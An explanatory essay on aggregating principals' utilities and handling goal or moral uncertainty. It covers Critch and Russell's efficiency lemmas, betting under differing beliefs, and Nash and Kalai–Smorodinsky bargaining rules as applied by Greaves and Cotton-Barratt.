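Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone agrees about the probabilities. Critch and Russell drop this assumption. In their set-up, a robot acts for two principals, Alice and Bob, who each have their own utility function and their own beliefs about how the world works. Let V₁(π) be the utility Alice expects from policy π under her beliefs, and V₂(π) the utility Bob expects from it under his. A policy is efficient if no other policy is a Pareto improvement on it.

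The Polytope Lemma states that a policy is efficient exactly when there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and adding up to one, for which the policy maximises

w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π).

The proof treats each policy as a point with coordinates V₁ and V₂. The problem is finite, so there are finitely many deterministic policies. The robot can also choose among them at random at the start, and these lotteries fill in the space between the points to form a polygon.

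Suppose first that π is efficient. Then no point of the polygon lies both above and to the right of π's point. The polygon and the region above and to the right of π's point are both convex, meaning that each contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Two convex sets that do not overlap can be separated by a straight line, which here passes through π's point. This line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the region above and to the right. Some weighted sum with no negative weights is therefore constant along the line. Every point of the polygon lies on the line or on the side where the sum is lower, so π maximises that sum.

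Suppose π maximises a weighted sum in which both weights are positive. A Pareto improvement on π would raise one of the two terms and lower neither, so it would raise the sum. But the sum is already at its maximum, so no Pareto improvement exists and π is efficient.

This second half of the proof fails if a weight is zero. Say the robot has a cake and some biscuits that only Bob likes. If Alice has a weight of one and Bob a weight of zero, giving Alice the cake and throwing the biscuits away maximises the weighted sum, although giving Bob the biscuits would be better for him and no worse for her. With a zero weight, maximising the sum guarantees only weak efficiency, meaning that no other policy is better for both. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, defined efficiency in this weaker sense, so the lemma was correct there. Critch and Russell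 adopt the stricter definition but still allow zero weights, so their version needs the correction.

Positive weights always give an efficient outcome, but requiring them can rule out other efficient outcomes, as *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) notes. This doesn't happen when the achievable set is a polygon, because every efficient point then lies on a strictly downward-sloping line with the whole polygon on or below it. It can happen when the frontier is smooth. For example, with square-root returns and finely divisible time, spending all the time on the left is efficient, but an agent with any credence in the right-hand function would spend some of its time on the right.

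In the Mixture Lemma, the weights become the probabilities of a biased coin that someone tosses out of a single agent's sight before it starts. With probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes and the agent is scored by her utility function. With probability w₂, the world works as Bob believes and the agent is scored by his. The agent's expected score is w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π), the same sum as before. So, given positive weights, a policy is efficient for the two principals exactly when it is best for one agent that treats the weights as its probabilities of facing Alice's problem or Bob's.

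If an agent has some credence in every goal and maximises expected reward, no bargain between those goals could improve its policy for all of them. Conversely, in finite problems, any efficient bargain is the policy that some uncertain agent would choose, though that agent's credences may be nothing like a real agent's.

### Where the weights come from

Tomasik's example shows how much a bargain between agents can differ from the choice of one uncertain agent. To make exact calculations possible, he assumes that if the welfarists get x, the ecologists can get at most 100 − x²/100. Suppose the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning a fight. An agent with 20% credence in the welfarists' goal and 80% in the ecologists' would choose the second outcome below.

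| Outcome | Animal welfarists | Deep ecologists |
|---|---|---|
| Fight for control | 20 | 80 |
| Best policy for an agent with 20% credence in the welfarists' goal | 12.5 | 98.4 |
| Nash bargaining solution, approximately | 34 | 88 |

The second outcome is efficient, but the welfarists would reject it because they expect more from fighting. The Nash bargaining solution gives both sides more than a fight would. An uncertain agent would choose the Nash outcome only if its credence in the welfarists' goal were about 40%, twice their chance of winning. The weights that describe a bargain are whatever numbers make the agreed outcome maximize the weighted sum, and we can usually work them out only after the parties have agreed.

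The lemmas therefore do not help to choose the weights. Critch points out that a policy that serves only the first player is efficient, although no one would expect two nations to agree to it. The weights may also not determine a single outcome. If two parties divide 100 turns between the ends of the three-square row, and crossing takes no time, every split is efficient and all splits tie under equal weights. If each party could secure 40 turns without a deal, the acceptable splits would give each between 40 and 60 turns, and these would still tie. Critch suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier is curved and each pair of weights determines one point.

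Between agents, the weights come from power, threats and fallback options. Tomasik accepts, with some regret, that compromises favour the powerful. He also thinks that a small movement which expects to grow should not settle too early, much as the founders of a promising company may turn down an early offer. A discovery can also give an agent leverage. Suppose a staple maximiser has one third of the power, a paperclip maximiser has two thirds, and someone finds a design for staples with paperclips inside them. The staple maximiser can now offer to use the design in return for more than a third of the resources. A single agent that was unsure whether to make staples or paperclips would use the design whenever it raised expected reward. The discovery would not increase the weight on the staple function, because reward functions do not bargain and the design would not make that function any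 more likely to be the right one.

One agent cannot extort itself in this way unless somebody designs the conflict into it, as Ecoffet and Lehman did with their tactically voting sub-agents. Unlike real parties, a reward function also has no private information to misreport. Critch notes that Alice may exaggerate what she could get without a deal so that Bob offers her more.

An uncertain agent's credences come from evidence, and with enough evidence the agent may not need to compromise at all. But agents with a conflict of interest, such as the ecologists and the welfarists, could agree about every fact of ecology and still want different futures. They may also resist having their goals changed. Tomasik cites the thought experiment of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people, which Gandhi would refuse because he does not want anyone killed now. An agent that is unsure of its goal,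 by contrast, expects to do better if it learns which goal is right. I think this is the most important difference, because it means that a seemingly fair settlement between two goals may only be a way to get by until the agent learns which one is right.

### Betting the cake

The parties' beliefs change what the robot should do in Critch and Russell's cake example. A whole cake is worth 30 to either person, and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, but neither cares about the colour.

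If the robot cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. They could instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Alice, by her own beliefs, expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, and Bob, by his, also expects 27, so both prefer the bet.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum cannot carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and cutting it in half scores 20. So Alice gets the cake if r is above two thirds, Bob gets it if r is below one third, and otherwise they share. The colour does not enter into it. (At exactly one third or two thirds the robot could use the colour to break a tie, but one of the two would still expect at most 20.)

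The weights have to change once the robot sees the cake, and the size of the change follows from the Mixture Lemma. Let o be the colour, let aₒ be what the robot does when it sees that colour, and let P₁(o) and P₂(o) be the probabilities that Alice and Bob give to it. Before anyone sees the cake, an efficient policy maximises

w₁ Σₒ P₁(o)U₁(aₒ) + w₂ Σₒ P₂(o)U₂(aₒ) = Σₒ [w₁P₁(o)U₁(aₒ) + w₂P₂(o)U₂(aₒ)].

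The robot can choose a separate action for each colour, so it should maximise each bracket separately. This means that after seeing colour o, it should multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to o. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.45 and 0.05, or 90% and 10% after rescaling. Alice's weight is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. The same calculation gives the bet for any starting weight between 2/11 and 9/11, or about 18% and 82%.

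Every new observation multiplies the weights again. Suppose that a new cake arrives each day and that Alice and Bob keep to their 90% forecasts. Each cake multiplies the ratio of their weights by nine in favour of whoever predicted its colour. If they start with equal weights, whoever has made more correct predictions, counting today's, gets today's cake, and they share it if they are tied. If every cake is red, Bob never gets any. He agreed to this because he thought such a run very unlikely. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract works only if the parties still honour it after the bets are settled. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and studied how it behaved in a small environment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

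For a single uncertain agent, the same rule is ordinary Bayesian updating. By Bayes' rule, an agent that sees colour o should believe that it faces Alice's problem with probability

w₁P₁(o) / [w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o)],

which is Alice's rescaled weight. Suppose that the cake belongs to either Alice or Bob, that the robot should serve the owner, and that it has even credence in each. It knows that the baker ices 90% of Alice's cakes red and 90% of Bob's green. When it sees a red cake, its credence that Alice is the owner rises to 90%. Giving her all of it has an expected reward of 27, and cutting it in half has one of 20. The policy and the numbers are the same as in the bet, but the colour is now evidence about which goal is right.

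When Alice and Bob agree about the colour, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal and the weights never change. Critch and Russell thus recover Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum as a special case. Similarly, an observation that is equally likely whichever goal is right leaves a single agent's credences in the goals unchanged.

Critch considers taking the hidden coin literally, as a fact that determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct. He finds this somewhat unnatural because it ties what is true to what ought to be done. But he suggests that a person who behaved this way might feel that they were answering a moral question by observing the world.

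### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob both expect 27 from the bet, but their forecasts cannot both be accurate. If we judge the bet by a single probability q that the cake is red, Alice's expected utility is 30q and Bob's is 30(1 − q), so the total is 30 whatever q is. Sharing gives them a total of 40. Under any single belief, the bet therefore lowers the total by 10, and at least one of them would be better off sharing.

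Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he argues that when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons, their agreement gives an observer no reason to prefer it too. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some expect it to bring an influx of goods and people that will end a backward way of life. The others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin holds that an international body should not treat this agreement as a reason to fund the bridge. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

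The war example fits the two movements well. If each side put its own chance of victory at 70%, each would value a fight at 70 and reject a compromise worth 60 to it. Yet by any shared estimate of the odds, a fight is worth 100 in total and the compromise 120. Tomasik lists such disagreement as one possible reason animals and people fight when they could settle.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that separates bets from other trades. A trade counts as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. Trading an apple for a banana because of a difference in taste passes. So can a deal between people with different beliefs. Suppose a cautious founder gives her company a 90% chance of success and sells half the profits to an investor who gives it 30%. The investor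 gains $5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so by his own estimate his expected gain is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million dollars. At the founder's 90% his expected gain would be larger, and she prefers the deal because it reduces her risk, so both prefer it under her belief. A bet between two people on the price of oil fails the test. The bet between Alice and Bob also fails, because Alice prefers it to sharing only if q is above two thirds, and Bob only if q is below one third.

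Two of the three, Gilboa and Samuelson, later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test might be too narrow for people who do not assign precise probabilities.

A formal result also supports the worry. Mongin explains that an observer who combines the preferences of people with different beliefs generally cannot both follow the standard theory of choice under uncertainty and respect every unanimous preference, unless one person's beliefs or values dictate the result. Critch and Russell's robot seems to manage both, which is possible because the value it places on Alice's share depends on the colour of the cake. When the cake is red, her utility counts nine times as much as Bob's. Mongin excludes utilities that depend on the state of the world in this way.

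How serious the objection is depends on the bet's purpose. I think an outside observer should not count the two 27s as a gain of 14 in welfare. But Critch aims partly to make a jointly owned machine attractive enough that rivals do not build competing ones, and rivals judge it by their own beliefs. The result also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have decided not to revise their own. If Alice thinks Bob has seen something she has not, she should want his information before betting against him, and Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange for it.

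The objection does not apply to an agent with one prior over goal and colour together. The robot that knew how the baker ices cakes used a single set of probabilities throughout. Before seeing the cake, it gave 45% to a red cake that belonged to Alice, 45% to a green one that belonged to Bob, and 5% to each of the other two combinations. By those probabilities, following the colour is worth 27 and sharing is worth 20, so the advantage of following the colour does not depend on two contradictory forecasts. If the robot had thought that the colour was unrelated to the owner, following it would have been worth only 15, and the robot would have shared the cake. Its prior may be mistaken, but that would be an ordinary factual error about how the baker ices cakes.

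Merging two people's outlooks into one agent requires more care. Suppose a designer treats an optimist's forecasts and values as one package and a pessimist's as another, and gives each package a credence of one half. Good news would then increase the weight of the optimist's values, even if the designer saw no connection between those values and the news. The agent's probabilities would be consistent, but they would link facts to goals in a way that nobody believed.

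### Refining goals and simulating agreement

So far, both the bargainers and the uncertain agent have taken their utility functions as given. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies what happens when agents first work out in more detail what they value. An arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. Dividing it looks like a pure conflict until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. If each puts 80% of the orange's value on the preferred part, each gets 50% of the value when they cut the orange in half and 80% when each takes the preferred part.

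London and Mohseni prove that, in a symmetric bargain of this kind, both parties can expect to do better under the Nash bargaining solution if they refine their values first. The result requires some chance that the parties weight the parts differently, and it assumes that neither expects reflection to raise or lower the value of an undivided share on average. They explain the result partly by saying that neither side's payoff can fall when more outcomes become possible and the disagreement point stays the same, but this is not true of the Nash solution in general. For example, suppose the parties get nothing without a deal and can reach (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and any lottery between them. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) also becomes possible, the solution moves there, and the second party loses 0.05. So outside the symmetric case, a party may have reason to be wary when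 the other side proposes to look for new options.

The same paper applies the idea to conflicts within one agent. Suppose one value favours an act and another favours not doing it. If the agent considers different ways of carrying out the act, it may find one that is best by both values, and then it need not weigh them against each other. London and Mohseni prove only that this can happen with positive probability, provided the agent does not rule it out beforehand. This kind of reflection would not help the three-square robot, whose reward functions already give an exact score to everything it can do. It might help a person torn between two loosely stated goals, and it resembles what the deep ecologists did when they noticed that they cared more about species than about the number of insects. Such reflection can reveal options that make it matter less which goal is right, but it provides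 no evidence about which one is.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from conflict between people and propose that AI systems should approximate the agreement that those affected would reach if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. One way they make this precise is to find the arrangement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without cooperating. Because this is hard to work out, the system should choose between methods that take less effort, such as following a rule, and those that take more, such as simulating the negotiation, according to what the case requires.

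The researchers tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a collaborator's protected file when the collaborator cannot be reached. In half of the cases, following the usual rule gave the right answer, and in the other half everyone would benefit if the agent broke it. Four language models did well on the first half whichever method they used. On the second half, models told to reason from rules did poorly, while models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but wrote the most text. Models told to first choose a method fell in between. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and marked as correct the answer that an ideal bargain would give, so the high scores show that models can follow instructions to reason this way but are weak evidence that real people would accept the resulting decisions.

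A system like this faces both of the problems that the lemmas connect, because the people it serves want different things and it is unsure what they want. Levine and colleagues' formula multiplies the gains of different people but averages over the system's uncertainty about how large those gains are. Multiplying and averaging can favor different ways of dividing the same cake. If Alice and Bob both have a claim to it and get nothing without a deal, cutting it in half gives a product of 20 × 20 = 400, while giving Alice all of it gives zero. But if only one of them owns it, and the robot is 80% sure that the owner is Alice, giving her all of it brings the owner a higher average gain than cutting it in half.

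## Choosing as if the goals bargained

An agent that is unsure of its goal can multiply the gains of its possible goals instead of averaging their scores. It then chooses what those goals would settle on if they were people striking a deal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a version of this in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides. Greaves notes in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that Bostrom did not specify how the delegates bargain or vote, so the idea gives no definite advice.

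Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make it definite by dropping the votes and keeping the bargain. They wrote a draft in 2019 and published a revised version in 2024. The parties are the moral theories in which the person has some credence. For each option a, including lotteries, let uᵢ(a) be its expected score under theory i, let dᵢ be the score of the disagreement point under theory i, and let pᵢ be the credence in theory i. The person should choose the option that maximises

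[u₁(a) − d₁]^p₁ × [u₂(a) − d₂]^p₂ × … × [uₙ(a) − dₙ]^pₙ,

leaving out any option that scores below the disagreement point under some theory. This is the Nash bargaining solution with credences as the parties' weights. Doubling the gain under a theory with 90% credence multiplies the product by 2^0.9, or about 1.87. Doubling the gain under a theory with 10% credence multiplies it by only about 1.07.

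Like any use of the Nash solution, the rule needs no common scale. Unlike My Favourite Theory, it is also unaffected if someone splits a theory with 60% credence into two identical versions with 30% each. The product stays the same because g^0.3 × g^0.3 = g^0.6. But the rule requires every theory to rank lotteries by their expected scores, so it cannot include a theory with cyclic rankings. Expected-reward maximisation has the same limitation.

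John Nash derived the equal-weight version from four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list. Rescaling a party's scores must not change the outcome, removing an option the parties would not have chosen must not change it either, no Pareto improvement may remain, and parties in identical positions must get identical results. Weighting the parties by unequal credences violates only the last condition.

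Economists also justify the Nash solution by modelling the bargaining process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a model in which two parties take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each refusal multiplies the pie's value by δ. The first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the pie, which is 2/3 when δ is 0.5 and 0.5025 when δ is 0.99. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches the Nash solution. This argument does not apply to the goals of one agent, which make no offers and lose nothing by waiting. Nash's four conditions apply better, since they only concern the outcome.

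### Stipulating the disagreement point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that there is probably no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. They propose choosing whichever disagreement point makes the resulting rule a good one, and list several candidates. The table applies these to the three-square robot, with 60% credence in the left-hand function and no crossing time. Scores are per turn, with the left-hand function first.

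| Disagreement point | Its scores | Scores of the bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|
| The worst available result under each function | 0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| A lottery in which each function's favourite option has a chance equal to the credence in that function | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Doing nothing, here staying in the middle | 0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Whatever is best on other grounds, here staying at the left end, where the charger is | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

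Because the frontier in this example is a straight line, each function gets its score at the disagreement point plus a share of what is left in proportion to its credence. If the robot would otherwise spend half its turns at the charger and the rest in the middle, the disagreement point is 0.5 and 0. Half a point per turn is left to share, so with credences of 60% and 40% the solution is 0.8 and 0.2. If the robot would otherwise spend every turn at the charger, nothing is left to share, and it stays at the left end even if its credence in the left-hand function is 1%.

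The worst available result depends on which options count. In the grant example, if the worst scores are taken over all the applications, including the hopeless rat research changes the choice from disease eradication to cash transfers. This doesn't happen if they are taken over the Pareto frontier, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat as a reason to prefer the frontier version. In the slides, Greaves uses the credence-weighted lottery instead.

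### What the compromise costs

With the worst results as the disagreement point, the robot splits its turns in proportion to its credences. At 60% credence, the split has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 a turn, compared with 0.60 for staying left. If p is the credence in the more likely reward function, the split lowers the expected reward by (2p − 1)(1 − p) a turn. This loss is zero at even credences, rises to 0.125 at 75%, and falls back to zero at certainty.

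The robot accepts this cost because the option with the highest product is also the one with the highest logarithm of the product, which is

Σᵢ pᵢ log[uᵢ(a) − dᵢ].

This is a credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. An agent that follows the rule therefore acts as if it were maximising expected reward and every goal had logarithmic returns, whatever their actual returns. Halving a goal's gain counts as the same loss whether the gain is large or small, and reducing it to zero counts as an infinite loss. With constant returns, the robot always gives each goal some turns if the disagreement point gives both goals zero.

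The agent averages over facts, takes the logarithm, and then averages over theories. This makes it cautious about which theory is right but neutral about every other risk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the effect with even credence in two theories and two equally likely states of the world. Option A scores 2 under the first theory and 1 under the second in one state, and the reverse in the other. Option B scores 2 under the first theory and 1 under the second in both states. Both options have an expected reward of 1.5, but A has an expected score of 1.5 under each theory, whereas B has expected scores of 2 and 1. With zero as the disagreement point, the products are 1.5 for A and √2, or about 1.41, for B, so the agent should choose A.

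One practical advantage of the rule is that an agent can apply it without knowing how fast returns diminish, provided x turns are worth xᵏ under both reward functions, with the same power k. The logarithm turns k into a multiplier on both terms, so k does not affect the best split, which matches the credences. At 60% credence, the favoured goal gets 60% of the turns whether returns are constant (k = 1) or follow a square root (k = ½). Maximising expected reward would give it 100% in the first case and 69% in the second.

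The two rules can also agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt start with two options, one scoring 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second, and the other scoring 0 and 1. They then add a third that scores 0.7 under both. The table compares the rules with and without the third option, again using the worst results as the disagreement point.

| Credence in the first theory | Third option available? | Scores under expected-reward maximisation | Expected reward | Scores under the bargaining rule | Expected reward |
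|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 1 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.52 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 80% | No | 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 80% | Yes | 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.8 and 0.47 | 0.73 |

Both rules choose the third option when credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. The limits are the same for both rules because the third option's gains are equal under the two theories, so one more unit of gain changes both logarithms by the same amount and only the credences matter. The rules differ above 0.7. At a credence of 0.8, the bargaining rule chooses a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the third option and a one-third chance of the first theory's favourite.

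The result also depends on the disagreement point. At 60% credence in the first theory, with the credence-weighted lottery as the fallback, the agent should give the first theory's top option a 12% chance and the third option an 88% chance. The first theory has the stronger bargaining position because the fallback is worth 0.6 under it and only 0.4 under the second.

### A split budget and a weighted coin

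Many donors divide their money between causes when they are unsure which matters more, and at first the bargaining rule seems to explain why. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor, James, who has a fixed budget and cannot decide how much animal suffering counts compared with human poverty. Suppose returns are constant and he has 60% credence in a theory that favours the poverty charity. To maximise expected reward, he must give everything to one charity, unless the two tie. Under the bargaining rule, with the worst results as the disagreement point, he can give 60% to poverty and 40% to animals.

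But he can just as well toss a weighted coin that sends the whole budget to poverty with a 60% chance and to animals with a 40% chance. The expected scores, and therefore their product, are the same as for the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split would be equally happy with the coin. They conclude that such people are either thinking of diminishing returns, in which case maximising expected reward can also recommend a split, or are wrong to think splitting is better.

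They consider the defence that if a thousand donors like James each toss the coin, about 600 of the budgets will go to poverty and 400 to animals, so the group will split its money. They answer that this uses a rule for one person's uncertainty to solve a coordination problem between many people, and that the individual's uncertainty should be dealt with first.

Greaves adds that people also feel inclined to hedge when their uncertainty is purely factual. If James were certain that only poverty mattered but unsure which of two poverty charities did more good per dollar, he might still want to support both. The bargaining rule gives him no reason to, because it averages over factual uncertainty in the ordinary way.

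These points show that the rule does not capture why people split, but they don't show that splitting is a bad choice. The split and the coin also tie only when returns are constant. With square-root returns, the split scores about 0.77 and 0.63 as shares of what the whole budget would achieve, while the coin still scores 0.6 and 0.4, so James should split.

The lottery is harder to accept when there is nothing to split. Greaves considers someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. Under the bargaining rule, this person should eat meat with 90% probability. The seriousness of the possible wrong has no effect, because the rule can measure it only against other differences between options within the same theory, and with two options there are none. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that an agent in this position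 could skip the lottery and take the option it favors most. The person would then eat meat for certain, and the stakes would still not matter.

### Independence

The standard theory of choice under risk includes an axiom called independence. It requires that someone who likes one option at least as much as another still does so when each is mixed with the same chance of a third option.

The bargaining rule violates this axiom. Suppose the three-square robot has even credences and the disagreement point is zero for both functions. Always left and always right tie because both have a product of zero. Mixing each option with always left by a fair coin toss breaks the tie. The first mixture is still always left, with a product of zero. The second is a toss between the two ends, which scores 0.5 under each function and has a product of 0.5, so it is strictly preferred. An expected-reward maximiser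 would be indifferent throughout, because all three options have an expected reward of 0.5.

The weights that the robot acts on help explain the violation. Any choice under the rule maximises a weighted sum of the scores, in which each goal's weight is its credence divided by its gain. With only the two ends available and 60% credence, these weights are 0.6/0.6 and 0.4/0.4, which are equal, so the robot chooses like an agent with even credences that happens to break the tie at 60 to 40. When the third option becomes available, the gains are 0.7 each, and the weights are in the ratio 60 to 40. The weights that would justify the robot's choice have changed with the available options, even though it has learned nothing about which goal is right.

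Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this as an objection by itself, since any rule that really differs from expected-reward maximisation must break one of the axioms behind it. But it has an awkward consequence. Suppose the robot tosses its coin and the coin lands on right. Both ends are still available and its credences are the same, so if it applies the rule again, it should toss again. It can act on a toss only if it commits to the result in advance.

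### Deciding two questions together or apart

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give more weight to an objection about how an agent divides up its decisions. Suppose Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to local homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours funding the extinction work. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless.

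| Combination | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Suppose Jenny applies the bargaining rule to each choice separately, with the worst results as the disagreement point. Each choice is then between two options with even credences, so she should toss a separate fair coin for each. Each of the four combinations has a one in four chance, and her expected score is zero under both theories. One of those combinations, killing someone and supporting the homeless, scores −9 under both.

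If she treats the two choices as one, the worst result on the frontier is −10 under each theory. Letting two die and funding the extinction work scores 9 under each theory, a gain of 19 under both. No other combination or lottery has a higher product of the two gains, so she should choose it.

The improvement comes from a trade. Jenny decides against the utilitarian view on the killing, which matters little under that view, and in its favor on the money, which matters a great deal. When she considers the killing alone, no other decision can make up for the utilitarian loss.

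An expected-reward maximiser does not need the trade. Suppose the scores in the table are on a common scale. On the first question, letting two die loses 1 point under utilitarianism and gains 19 under common-sense morality, so Jenny lets them die. On the second, funding the extinction work gains 19 under utilitarianism and loses 1 under common-sense morality, so she funds it. She reaches the combination worth 9 under both theories whether she decides the questions together or separately.

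That advantage depends on setting the scale once for both questions. If Jenny rescaled the scores separately for each question to give the theories the same range, the differences of 1 and 19 would both become 1 and each question would be a tie. Greaves similarly notes in the slides that the results of the bargaining approach depend on what counts as the full set of options, as do those of versions of expected-reward maximisation that set the scale by the spread of the scores.

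Jenny can easily consider two choices together, but the same reasoning applies to every other choice she will ever make. Only a complete plan for her life would leave nothing out, and nobody can draw one up. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard any smaller grouping as arbitrary, so they want a rule that gives roughly the same answer for many ways of grouping decisions. Kaczmarek and colleagues, however, think there is a principled way to choose a grouping.

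### Tiny credences

Critics of expected-reward maximisation often object that a theory with a tiny credence can determine what a person does if enough is at stake under it. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion times the number of humans, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving insect suffering. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises expected-reward maximisation and proposes non-fanatical alternatives.

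The bargaining rule often prevents this kind of takeover. Suppose the robot has 99% credence in the left-hand function and 1% in the right-hand one, and the disagreement point is zero for both. Under the bargaining rule, it spends 1% of its turns on the right, even if the right-hand function gives a million points a turn. An expected-reward maximiser would spend every turn on the right as soon as that function gave more than 99 points a turn.

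Heiyau's case shows that the bargaining rule provides this protection only for moral uncertainty. If she treats insect sentience as a factual question within a single moral theory, she averages over it before taking any logarithm, and the insects still dominate that theory's scores.

For some disagreement points, a theory with a tiny credence takes over even when the uncertainty is moral. Let option A be the favourite of the likely theory and option B the favourite of the unlikely one, with credences p₁ and p₂, and suppose both score at least as well as the disagreement point under each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the agent should choose B outright if

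p₂/p₁ > {[u₁(A) − u₁(B)] / [u₁(B) − d₁]} × {[u₂(B) − d₂] / [u₂(B) − u₂(A)]}.

The first fraction is what the likely theory loses by conceding B, divided by what it still gains over the disagreement point. If failing to agree would be disastrous by the likely theory's measure, this fraction is tiny, and a tiny credence in the other theory is enough for the concession.

For example, suppose a city can buy vaccine A, which saves 1,000 people, or vaccine B, which saves 995 people and also protects some animals. Its officials have 99% credence in a theory that counts only human lives and 1% in one that counts only animals. If the disagreement point is to buy nothing, the first fraction is 5/995, or about 0.005, and the second is 1. The credence ratio is 1/99, or about 0.010, so the officials should buy B, even though five more people will die and they almost entirely reject the theory that favours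 it. They should buy B as long as it saves more than 990 people. They would also choose B if they maximised expected reward with equal ranges and counted buying nothing among the options.

The unlikely reward function can also gain from a disagreement point that already favours it. If, without a deal, the robot would spend 90% of its turns on the right and the rest in the middle, then with a deal it spends 90.1% of them on the right, even though the right-hand function has only 1% credence.

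Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not assume that fanaticism is always a fault. Someone almost certain of consequentialism may be right to refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good because she has a small credence in a rule against killing. They also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any decision theory that avoids fanaticism is "timid", meaning that someone who follows it will sometimes turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the possible payoff to avoid an arbitrarily small fall in the chance of getting it.

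A different problem arises with theories under which nothing matters. If a theory gives every option the same score, the gain under that theory is always zero, which makes the whole product zero. Greaves lists this as an open problem, since even a slight credence in such a theory leaves the rule with almost nothing to recommend. In expected-reward maximisation, the theory adds the same amount to every option and so has no effect on the choice. One could exclude indifferent theories from the bargain, but then a trivial change could take a theory from no influence to the full influence its credence gives it, because the rule ignores how strong a theory's preferences are.

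### Another bargaining solution

Some of these results depend on Nash's product, but economists have proposed other bargaining solutions. The best-known alternative, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, is the efficient outcome at which every party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain over the disagreement point.

Garrido-Merchán compares the two solutions for two people dividing a pie. One values a share x at x, the other values a share y at √y, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x), which gives the first person two thirds of the pie and results in utilities of 0.667 and 0.577. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires x = √(1 − x), which gives the first person 61.8% of the pie and both people a utility of 0.618. The second person does worse under Nash because a small share already gives them much of their maximum utility, so a further slice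 raises their utility by a smaller proportion than it would the first person's.

The same numbers apply to an agent that gives equal credence to two goals, one with constant returns to time and the other with square-root returns. The agent spends 67% of its time on the first goal under the Nash rule and 62% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If it instead maximised expected reward, with each goal scored from 0 to 1, it would spend 75% of its time on the first goal.

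The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution keeps Nash's invariance to scale, as Kaczmarek and colleagues note, although Garrido-Merchán suggests otherwise. Multiplying a party's scores by ten multiplies both its gain and its maximum gain by ten, so their ratio stays the same. The solution does give up Nash's condition that removing unchosen options must not change the outcome. An unchosen option can affect the outcome if it raises the most that one party could gain.

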